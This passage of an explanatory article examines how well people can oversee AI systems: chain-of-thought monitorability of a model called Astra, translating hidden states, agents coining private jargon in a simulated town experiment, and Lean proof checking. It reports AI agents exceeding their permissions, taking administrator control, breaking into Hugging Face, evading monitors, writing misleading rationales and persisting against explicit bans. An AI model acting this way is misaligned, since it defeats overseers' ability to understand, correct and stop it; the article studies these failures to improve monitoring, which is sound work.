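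Pachocki's reply is a good answer to the fear that Astra had stopped reasoning in words, but it is less reassuring about later models, because the number of passes can be easy to change. Whoever runs the research model in the table, for example, can choose 8 passes or 64. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard.

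Practical constraints also limit how many times a model should loop. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved their model slightly, but not enough to justify the extra computation. Each added pass increases the computation per token, so a company with a fixed budget has to balance more passes against a longer chain of thought. Nobody has publicly shown the best balance for the largest models.

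Outsiders cannot check the "factor of two". Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard measure, roughly the longest series of computations a model can do without putting anything into words. Companies could publish this figure without revealing the rest of a model's design. Pachocki and Greenblatt both signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. That paper asked developers to report changes of this kind, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

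The paper's first two authors later worked at OpenAI, which dismissed them and a third safety researcher around the start of October. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had been pressing for commitments to keep reasoning monitorable and linked their dismissal to this work. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

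### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. In the main tests, Astra did a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about Astra's work, such as whether a planted hint had influenced the answer. The score combined the share of real cases the monitor caught with the share of innocent cases it cleared, so flagging everything would not produce a high score.

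| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of text |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths of text |

Most of the drop in the first row came from chains of thought that were short or empty. When Astra wrote as much as Sol, the gap mostly closed. The improvement in the second row is partly real, since Astra's final answers sometimes cited the hint more openly, but some of it came from flaws in the tests.

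AISI measured how much Astra can do without written reasoning. It had models answer competition maths problems immediately, then estimated how long a person would need for problems each model gets right half the time. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, an almost ninefold increase that OpenAI describes as about an order of magnitude. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

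Understanding AI reports that, in a separate test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On a task where Fable had a 50 percent chance, Astra would have about a 90 percent chance.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI told models to follow odd rules there, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. In one test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, so a reader could not have learned from the text how it found the answer.

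According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could also sometimes avoid detection by monitors when testers told it to.

OpenAI released the model because other tests suggested that it breaks fewer rules. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from the company's own staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so if Astra writes down less of what would reveal it, some of the decrease could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI says it will not let monitorability fall further than a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are safe, but the system card does not give the limit.

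### Whether the loop is to blame

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Pachocki had already written that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on the architecture.

Raschka also doubts that looping is the cause. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80 percent more tokens to reach a similar level of performance, yet few people would call Sol much harder to understand. A plausible explanation for the shorter texts is that a more capable model needs fewer written steps, just as a well-prepared student needs less scratch paper in a maths exam. But if a model writes down no reasoning, a monitor has nothing to check, whether the model is hiding something or just found the problem easy.

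Two months later, OpenAI's own researchers gave the architecture a larger role. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reason without writing from its ability to control what it writes. Some architectural changes improve the first ability, and so does lower perplexity, which means that the model predicts text better. Training by trial and error and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI's denial in September was about the second ability, so it is compatible with the paper, but the critics had been worried mainly about the first.

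draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models which predict text better can do more without a chain of thought, and argues that a looped design can add to this. If so, banning loops would slow the loss but not stop it, because every company is trying to make its models better at predicting text.

The public figures cannot show how much the loop contributed in Astra. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, while AISI compared its maths results with Sol's. Only OpenAI could test the loop's contribution properly, by training two versions of Astra on the same data, one with the loop and one without, and comparing what each can do before it writes anything.

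Developers may be able to recover some of the loss by training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought helps to predict its output. This made all three models they tested easier to monitor, after they had deliberately made the models' reasoning harder to monitor. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to hide things. But a chain of thought can help to predict an answer and still leave out the real reason for it.

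### What actions alone do not show

Suppose the agent booking a train to the wedding buys a £95 ticket although the traveller's limit was £80. A record of its actions would contain a search, a completed form and a payment. The agent may have thought the limit excluded booking fees, decided that arriving by noon mattered more, or lost track of the limit. The traveller would correct each mistake differently, but the actions look the same in all three cases.

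The chain of thought can also give an earlier warning. If the agent writes "£95 is over the limit, but it arrives on time" before it pays, a monitor could stop the purchase. An observer who sees only actions has to recognise the problem from the payment request itself. At the startup PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the company's database with a single request.

OpenAI found that monitors could often catch highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. Monitors have more trouble when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its answers do not show whether it was incapable or holding back, and someone deciding whether to trust it with a dangerous task needs to know which it was.

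### Readable text that misleads

Seeing more of a model's reasoning does not always help an observer catch violations. In a simulated security test by AISI, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the reviewer missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result. Plausible explanations in the chain of thought may have made the violations look acceptable. Models from the same family may also share blind spots, as the two Patriot units did when the second confirmed the first one's error.

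Given this, a company should test whether its own monitor does better with or without the reasoning text, even though the earlier finding that reading it usually helps still holds.

A chain of thought can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When OpenAI tested Astra on health questions, the patient's opinion shifted the model's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared independent of that opinion.

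A written explanation that doesn't mention a hint may still be partly true. In a paper published in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the simpler test of whether they mentioned the hint were faithful by other measures. A reader may therefore follow much of the real reasoning but miss why it went in that direction.

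Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models on four kinds of reasoning trace: raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1, summaries of that reasoning, explanations written after the fact, and verifiably correct step-by-step solutions generated by a program. They also asked 100 people to rate how easy each kind was to interpret. Models trained on the raw reasoning performed best, but people rated it the least interpretable. A company that chooses training text only by how well the trained models perform may end up with the kind that people find hardest to follow.

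Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many lapsed into illegible passages before giving a clear final answer. When a model had to continue from only the legible parts, its accuracy fell by 53 percent, so the illegible passages apparently helped it reach correct answers. AISI found Astra's reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with more phrases of unclear meaning than in earlier models. Some of these phrases may be jargon that a reader could learn, like the private vocabulary that groups of agents develop.

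Reasoning that looks like a careful record of a method may not describe what the model did. Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find routes through mazes, using the steps of a standard search procedure as the reasoning. They trained other models on mazes paired with steps from different mazes. These models solved mazes about as well, and sometimes better, although the steps they wrote had nothing to do with the maze they were solving. Astra may behave differently from small models trained only on mazes, but the result shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are valid.

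### Interrupting and editing the reasoning

A person who reads a chain of thought may want to change it. A written plan is easy to change, as when a programmer corrects a coding agent's plan before approving it. The traveller could replace "spend at most £95" with "spend at most £80" and let the agent continue. She needs no special knowledge to do this, and she can read the next few lines to see whether the agent has taken the change into account.

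Pang and colleagues (2025) built a tool called Hippo that arranges a model's reasoning as a tree of topics, which the user can edit while the model works. In a study with 16 people, users could quickly spot and interrupt mistaken reasoning and steer the model towards answers that suited them. The group was small, and the tasks were decisions with uncertain trade-offs, where the right answer depends largely on the user's preferences.

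Software can make such changes too. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences, such as a reminder to follow a particular instruction, into the reasoning of openly available models. This increased refusals of unsafe requests by up to 40 percent.

The timing of an intervention matters, though. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested how models respond when someone stops them early or gives them new information while they are reasoning. Models that did well without interruption could lose up to 60 percent of their performance if the update came late. Some kept reasoning inside the final answer. Others stopped reasoning and answered wrongly, or began to doubt correct information. So a traveller who changes her budget just as the agent finishes its plan may get a better result by having it start again.

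An edit can also have less effect than the person expects. Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much single sentences affect a model's final answer by having the model rewrite a sentence many times and comparing the answers that followed. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have the most effect, so correcting a line of arithmetic may do little to change the answer.

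In a follow-up, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that inserting sentences the model had not written into its reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions. Sampling several continuations from the model and choosing one with the desired content worked better. Deleting a sentence was also unreliable because the model often wrote the same idea again a few lines later. A deletion works only if the idea stays out, so someone has to keep checking after the work resumes.

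Editing the reasoning text is thus a weaker form of control than it looks, and it requires access to that text. Most of Astra's users see only a summary, and changing the summary would not change the reasoning behind it. They can stop the model or send it a new message, much as Summer Yue did with her email agent.

People can't edit a hidden state the way they can edit a sentence. They can't search 4,096 numbers for the one that means £80, because a model usually spreads each fact over many numbers and uses each number for many facts. Researchers can add a pattern of numbers that pushes a model towards a broad tendency, such as being more polite. This technique, called steering, is much less precise than replacing one figure in a sentence, and it can change other behaviour as well.

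Looping does leave some intermediate results to inspect. If developers train a model to work with different numbers of passes, they can convert the hidden state after each pass into the token the model would have written if it had stopped there. A monitor could record where this token changed between passes. These records would show where the extra passes made a difference, but the reason would rarely be clear from a single token.

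### Translating hidden states into words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are meant to produce whole descriptions of hidden states. They use two models, both adapted from the model under study. One describes a hidden state in ordinary text, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that text alone.

This round trip tests a description without anyone needing to know the right translation. Suppose the hidden state comes from the moment when the booking agent chooses a train. If the first model writes "comparing prices, leaning towards the 9:15", and the second can rebuild a list of numbers close to the original from that text, the description must have preserved much of the information. A description about the weather would normally produce a poor reconstruction.

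A good reconstruction does not prove that every word of the description is true. The description might contain a false detail, such as the traveller being in a hurry, that has little effect on the rebuilt numbers. It might also leave out something small but important. With the sizes used earlier, a description of 100 tokens can hold at most about 1,760 bits, while the hidden state can hold 65,536. If the description left out the agent's decision to ignore the price limit, the numbers could still match closely, but the person relying on the translation would not learn of that decision from it. The two models could even come to use certain words as a private code, in which case the numbers would be rebuilt accurately but a human reader would misunderstand the text.

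People therefore need other checks. They could hide a known fact in the model's instructions and see whether the translation reveals it, or change the fact and see whether the translation changes too. These tests are easiest for facts that someone already knows to look for.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

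In principle, people could also use the second model to intervene. Someone could change "leaning towards the 9:15" to "leaning towards the 10:05", have the model turn the new sentence into numbers, and put those numbers back into the agent. But the new numbers would lose whatever the description left out, and the agent might reach the old conclusion again from the rest of its context, as models do when someone deletes a sentence from their written reasoning.

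## Messages between AI agents: Emergence World and OpenAI's message board

AI agents usually message one another in words, which should be easier to supervise than hidden states. But in an experiment published in September 2026, groups of agents developed so much vocabulary of their own that outsiders could no longer follow much of their conversation. A few months earlier, agents at OpenAI had left one another notes, at least some in plain English, on an improvised message board. Staff saw the board and let the work continue.

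### Eighty agents in eight towns

Emergence, an AI company in New York, ran the experiment *Emergence World 2*. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that the company put ten agents in each of eight simulated towns with the same rules. Seven towns each ran on a single model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max), and the eighth used a mixture of models. The agents could visit more than 34 places and use over 120 tools, and the towns had real news and New York's current weather.

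Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the agents also earned a digital currency, voted, and could amend their town's constitution if at least 70 percent of the surviving agents agreed. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, but the Grok town ended on the fourth day, after all ten agents had run out of energy. Emergence also staged crises, including phishing attacks and a forged memo about a law that would shut the towns down, so the agents often talked under pressure.

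*Emergence World* (2026), a paper on the experiment's first season, says that the platform assembles a new prompt for each agent at the start of every turn. The prompt contains the agent's name and profession, the time, the weather and a list of its relationships, including how much it trusts each of the others. If the second season worked the same way, a phrase could spread without anyone retraining a model. One agent would write it in a message, and others would read it and use it in their replies.

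The phrase that spread furthest was "ledger remembers who". Agents in the Mistral town used it almost 5,000 times, or about 31 times per agent per day. It reminded agents that the town kept a shared record of everyone's actions and that others would judge them by it. Such a reminder could be useful in a town where agents had reputations to lose. But language models also tend to repeat text that is already in their context, so the count alone doesn't show that the phrase served a purpose.

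### Who judged the messages unintelligible

News reports said people could not understand up to half of some agents' messages. Fernández de Lis reports that the share of messages the researchers could not understand peaked in the first days at nearly 55 percent for Gemini, 50 percent for GPT and over 40 percent for Claude. DeepSeek's share reached 20 percent, while Qwen's and Mistral's stayed below 5 percent almost throughout.

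The Insider, a Russian news site whose journalists read Emergence's full report, describes the measurement differently. Other language models were instructed to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning of each message. They rated 40 percent of messages unintelligible in the Gemini town, 35 percent in the GPT town and 30 percent in the Claude town. These lower figures may be averages over the whole run, which would be consistent with higher peaks early on. The Insider stresses that they are not the share of messages that human readers failed to decipher.

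Emergence had a practical reason to automate supervision of its agents' conversations. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that the agents produced 7.86 million words of conversation. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 524 hours, or 13 working weeks, to read it all. Supervising the agents this way would have been impractical even if every message had been in perfect English.

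Still, a model's guess about what people would understand needs to be tested on people. Emergence could have asked engineers to paraphrase a few hundred messages, then compared the paraphrases with what the agents did next. This would also catch messages that readers wrongly think they understand, which may be more dangerous than obvious nonsense.

The judging models flagged fewer than 5 percent of messages in the Qwen and Mistral towns, which is somewhat reassuring about the method because it means they weren't flagging everything that looked slightly odd. They may still have been harsher on some styles of writing than on others. A town can also have its own catchphrases and remain easy to follow, as Mistral's did. Its agents repeated "ledger remembers who" thousands of times, and an outsider can more or less guess what it means.

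### Two phrases decoded

Researchers did work out many of the expressions. The table gives three of them, with the counts that Fernández de Lis reports.

| Phrase | Town | Uses | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean null | GPT | 863 | A verified absence of a signal, which counts as evidence |
| Name-first | Claude | 1,065 | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's own name to it |
| Cold read | Mixed | 1,472 | An independent check that settles a dispute |

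If an agent in the GPT town wrote "clean null on the second payment", it would mean that somebody had looked properly and established that there was no second payment. A newcomer might think that the search had failed or that the record was blank. An overseer who misread the phrase this way might not realise that the other agents were now treating the matter as proven. When the stall warning fell silent on Flight 447, the crew had no way to tell whether the silence meant that there was no stall or that the check had failed.

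The other example is harder to understand. An agent in the Claude town described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". According to The Insider, "cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the sentence presumably means that a document had become more accurate with each of three reviews. Readers need that definition to work out the meaning, even if they know every word in the sentence.

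The researchers could not interpret some phrases, including "mouthless action-change" and "True Kintsugi". Kintsugi is the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery with gold, but a reader who knows this still cannot tell what the agents thought had been broken or how they had mended it.

### Whether it is ordinary jargon

People who work together also develop expressions that outsiders can't follow. The linguist Tony Thorne of King's College London compared the agents' messages to James Joyce and to professional jargon. The SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) argues that the agents were compressing their messages, not encrypting them, and that a reader can work out what the parts mean.

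AI agents can develop conventions without intending to hide anything. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, describes experiments with groups of 24 to 200 agents, based on a "naming game" that researchers had used to study conventions among people. Pairs of agents had to agree on a name for something, and the group as a whole arrived at shared conventions although nobody had told it which to adopt.

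According to The Insider, Emergence's researchers also accept that shared jargon does not by itself show deliberate concealment. But Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) quotes the company's executive chair, Satya Nitta, as saying there is clear evidence of agents trying to be less transparent than expected. The vocabulary can't support that claim. According to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), the researchers also report that agents tried to conceal some of their activities, but that is a separate finding that needs its own evidence.

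The agents' language in the GPT and Gemini towns probably needs different explanations. According to Actualno, agents in the GPT town dropped grammar and shortened their messages, which is consistent with professional shorthand. Shorthand doesn't explain the language in the Gemini town, which had the highest share of unintelligible messages, because agents there became more long-winded and filled their messages with jargon.

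*GlossoGen* (2026) is a more controlled test of when agents depart from English. It measured how English-like the messages were by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model trained on English. If GPT-2 gave each successive token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Stranger text scores higher. Agents with no need to depart from English scored lower.

The researchers then compared messages from the most and least successful runs in a setting with a 150-second budget. Messages in the successful runs were not only abbreviated but also followed a system that was unclear to a reader. The researchers argue that most people would struggle to decode them without a lot of time and context. So in some tasks, the agents that communicate best may be the hardest for people to follow. Perplexity alone cannot establish this, since a list of part numbers would also have high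 perplexity under GPT-2, and "a paper that ate three cold hands" is hard to understand even though it contains only common words.

A glossary would directly test the jargon explanation. Suppose a reader understands 60 of 100 messages, then receives a list of the agents' terms. If the reader then understands 95, the problem was mostly vocabulary. If the figure rises only to 65, the agents must be relying on something the list leaves out, such as earlier events. Outsiders could not run this test in September because Emergence had announced the full transcripts but not yet released them, according to SmarterArticles.

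Even ordinary jargon is a bigger obstacle for someone supervising agents than for a new nurse on a ward. The nurse can ask a colleague, and what she learns will be useful for years. The agents' vocabulary formed within days and differed from town to town, so a glossary written for one town may be useless for another. A supervisor could ask the agents to define their terms, but would have to check the definitions against the agents' actual usage.

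People could not always control the agents even when they understood them. Inc. Russia reports that agents in the Claude town decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation, and four people replied. The agents kept this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When Emergence finally closed off contact, the agents took a "vow of silence" and their messages to one another fell by about 81 percent, which left researchers much less conversation to monitor.

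### Facebook's negotiators, Translating Neuralese and Gibberlink

Researchers had seen agents drift away from English before. In 2017 Facebook's AI laboratory trained pairs of agents to negotiate over how to divide a set of objects. The laboratory rewarded the agents for good deals but not for grammatical sentences, and their messages turned into repetitive strings of English words. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) recounts that the researchers adjusted the model. They did so because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people. Newspapers later claimed, wrongly, that Facebook had shut down a dangerous AI in a panic.

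The drift in Emergence's towns is harder to explain than the drift at Facebook, because nobody was training Emergence's agents to win anything. It is also harder to prevent, because Facebook could change the training to reward plain English, while a company that rents a finished model can only ask for it in the instructions.

In the same year, Andreas, Dragan and Klein published *Translating Neuralese*, about agents that send one another lists of numbers. No dictionary existed for these messages, and no one had examples of them paired with English translations. The paper therefore treats a message and an English sentence as translations of each other if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world.

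For example, two cars approach a junction, and neither can see where the other is. One sends a list of numbers. The translator compares where a listener would place the sender after receiving the numbers with where it would place the sender after hearing "I'm coming from the north". If the two match closely, that sentence is a good translation. Anthropic's newer method for translating hidden states checks whether a description can reproduce the numbers, while this older one checks whether it would lead the listener to the same conclusion. Both depend on English having a sentence for what the agents are communicating.

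The Gibberlink demonstration of February 2025 seemed much more alien than any of these exchanges, but it was far easier to decode. Two programmers at a hackathon staged a phone call in which one voice agent asked another about a hotel for a wedding. Once the agents had established that both were AI systems, they switched from speech to chirps, as the programmers had instructed. The chirps were text encoded as sound by a publicly available program.

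Millions of people watched the video, and some mistook the chirps for a secret language. Gibberlink was a machine-only format, but anyone with the same program could turn the chirps back into the exact text. The towns' messages could be displayed without decoding, but no tool could reliably explain what they meant.

### Passing hidden states instead of words

Agents can communicate without words. When one agent writes a message, its model has to run once for every token, and the receiving agent then has to process those tokens to build its own hidden states. If both run on the same model, much of this computation goes into turning hidden states into words and back. Passing the hidden states directly avoids that work and preserves details that the words would have left out.

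Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents play different roles, such as planning a solution and criticising it. Each agent reasons in hidden states, as Meta's Coconut did, and passes its stored intermediate results to the next. Only the last agent writes an answer in words.

Across nine sets of test problems, the system was about four times as fast as agents that exchanged text, and wrote 70.8 to 83.7 percent fewer tokens. It was also up to 14.6 percent more accurate than the systems the researchers compared it with. These are large savings for a company that runs millions of agents, but the researchers tested only fairly small models, on problems with definite answers. Agents that run on different models would also need a converter, because the same numbers represent different things in different models.

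An observer of such a system could still see which agent sent each message, when, and to whom. They could also see any action in the outside world, because an agent has to call a tool in a format the tool accepts, and they could read the final answer, which would be in words. But if the critic agent had persuaded the planner agent to drop a safety check, the observer would see that the check never happened but not why.

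The observer could learn more by experimenting. If someone had saved the numbers that passed between two agents, the observer could give them to a fresh copy of the receiving model and question it in English. The observer could also block the transfer and see whether the receiver acted differently. Written messages rarely allow such clean tests, because people seldom know which sentence mattered. However, the copy's answers might leave out anything the observer didn't think to ask about.

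Keeping the records would also take a lot of storage. If a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, each token takes up about 147 kilobytes (36 × 2,048 × 2 bytes), and a message of 1,000 tokens takes up about 147 megabytes. The same message in English would fit in about five kilobytes. A company investigating an incident a month later might find that it had kept the texts but deleted the numbers.

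### The message board at OpenAI

The agents at OpenAI had no such format. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the message board to 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in an internal service that supplied software packages, in case another agent had the file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and began to write their own.

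OpenAI had not intended its agents to communicate in this way. Over the following weeks, some of them used the board to share what they had learned about getting past their environment's limits. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to solve a cybersecurity test and had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in before the break-in.

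| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents used the board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the internal network | On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents made the package service unavailable | |
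| 5 July | Another alert led to evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19 July | A third alert pointed to unusual activity by agents | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |
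| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in | It informed Hugging Face and contained the agents |

The responders to the 27 June alert worked out that agents in the test were using the package service as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. They knew these central facts a week before the service failed and two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

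OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. The alert probably looked less serious because the test was meant to measure how well models could find and exploit software weaknesses, so signs of hacking may have suggested that the test was going as planned. The staff needed to judge whether the agents were doing something the test did not call for. Cooperation between the agents was a strong sign that they were, because they were supposed to be working separately.

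The response on 5 July was much firmer, but it dealt with the damaged service and not with the agents' cooperation. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew of and restarted the tests two days later. According to the company, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or why communication between the agents mattered. The on-call staff had identified the board the week before, but somewhere between them and the people who approved the restart, this information was lost or no longer seemed important.

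While the board was available, OpenAI trained an internal research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents running on this model set up the new board on 8 July. Stopping the work in May might have prevented the model from practising this kind of collaboration, though no one can say whether it would have found the method anyway.

OpenAI moved quickly once it recognised what was happening on 19 and 20 July. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. People could therefore stop the agents, but for almost eight weeks after the internal team's observation in May, they had no shared understanding that they should.

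### Seeing, understanding and acting

Researchers had every message from Emergence's towns but could not follow many of them. Responders at OpenAI understood enough of what they saw to describe the message board correctly, yet the work continued. A better translator would have helped researchers follow the towns' messages, but it would not have changed the 27 June decision at OpenAI, because staff already knew that the agents were talking to one another.

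The contrast between the two cases is only partial. Exame reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found the attacking agents' conversations so compressed and jumbled that its researchers had trouble interpreting them. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in the break-in. A responder trying to read the whole board in July might therefore have struggled much as Emergence's researchers did. Even so, the existence of the notes was cause for concern, whether or not a responder could understand all of them.

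This suggests that supervisors should watch the pattern of communication as well as its content. Software can detect that agents in separate runs are exchanging files, or that the number of messages has doubled overnight, whatever language the agents use and even if they are exchanging hidden states. These signals reveal little about what the agents intend. OpenAI points out that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and many products depend on it. But the signals are a good reason for a person to look more closely, especially where the designers intended no communication.

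A person can also read agents' messages and understand the problem but be unable to stop it. The Insider describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki to share ways around restrictions. Researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to autonomous programs. When a moderator began deleting the pages, the agents made backups and told one another where to continue. OpenAI has disputed the researchers' description of this activity as attempted hacking, but under either description the moderator had no way to switch off the programs.

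### Paging people and pausing the work

Following the incident, OpenAI plans to improve monitoring and alerts, monitor its models' chains of thought more, and centralise how it responds to incidents. It has also changed when tests can resume after a stop. In early July, the cybersecurity tests restarted as soon as staff had made their repairs. After 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test involved entirely and did not let even lower-risk cybersecurity tests resume automatically. Each type of work now needs its own approval, with limits on network access and requirements for monitoring and review.

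Centralising the response should make it less likely that a discovery stays within one team. For this to work, a rule has to specify which events require staff to page someone (send an urgent call that the person must answer), who that person is, how soon they must reply, and whether the agents keep working until they do. The UN regulation on automated cars has an equivalent rule for drivers, under which the car stops if the driver does not respond.

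Pausing a test is much easier than stopping a car on a motorway, let alone an airliner, because a test carries no passengers and staff can usually run it again. Bainbridge's advice that a plant should shut down automatically if it can do so with little loss therefore applies well to tests. But a pause that begins only when nobody answers would not have helped on 27 June, when the on-call staff did answer and advised against stopping. Certain events, such as unplanned communication between separate runs, would have to trigger a pause that lasts until someone with wider responsibility gives a reason to continue.

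Pausing can be well worth it even when an alert is probably harmless. Suppose a pause costs $10,000 in lost work and would prevent a serious incident costing $5 million. The pause is then worth making whenever the chance of an incident is above 0.2 percent (10,000 ÷ 5,000,000), so an on-call engineer who is 99 percent sure that nothing is wrong should still stop the run. Engineers are unlikely to reason like this at night if their colleagues will complain about the lost work in the morning, which is a reason to set the threshold in advance.

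If staff had to clear 50 harmless pauses a week, they would soon approve each restart without reading the evidence, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts. The list of events that trigger a pause therefore has to be short, and someone has to revise it when an item keeps turning out to be harmless.

Restarting the agents needs at least as much care as pausing them. On 7 July, OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the people in charge could not have explained how the agents had been working together. A stricter rule would have required that explanation before the restart, as well as a test in an isolated environment to see whether the agents would try again.

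A pause also has to reach every copy of the model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving this family of research models had stopped. Six days later, OpenAI found another version still running.

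## Lean: using proofs that people do not read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge published about 17 million lines of computer code instead of an ordinary written proof. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

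OpenAI's staff had to understand what their agents were doing to decide whether to stop them. A mathematician who wants to use Alpöge's theorem does not need to understand how Claude found the proof, or even how the proof works. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language with a checker that tests every step. People still have to read the theorem itself and make sure it means what they think it means.

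### How Lean checks a proof

An ordinary proof is an argument meant to convince other mathematicians, and it does not always succeed. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of packing spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, 12 referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99 percent sure it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to his *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

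In Lean, the statement of a theorem is written in a formal language, and a proof is an object that a computer can examine. Every object has a type, much as a spreadsheet cell can hold a date or a price. A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the object's type and compares it with the statement.

A tiny theorem from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* is that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. One way to write it is:

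```
theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and h is the name of an assumed proof that p and q are both true.

| Line | What it means | Must a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| First | For any statements p and q, if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true | Yes, because this is the claim |
| Second | Take the proof of p and the proof of q, and put them in the opposite order | No, because Lean checks it |

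A small program called the kernel does the final check. The first line requires a pair of proofs, first of q and then of p. In the second line, h.right is a proof of q and h.left is a proof of p, so the pair fits. If they were swapped, the check would fail because there would be a proof of p where the theorem needs a proof of q.

The author could also replace the second line with "by grind", which tells Lean to search for a proof itself. The search software is complicated and may have bugs, but the kernel still checks any proof it finds. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a careful professor or an unreliable AI model wrote it, so a reader can skip the proof even if it is 17 million lines long.

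### Checking the checker

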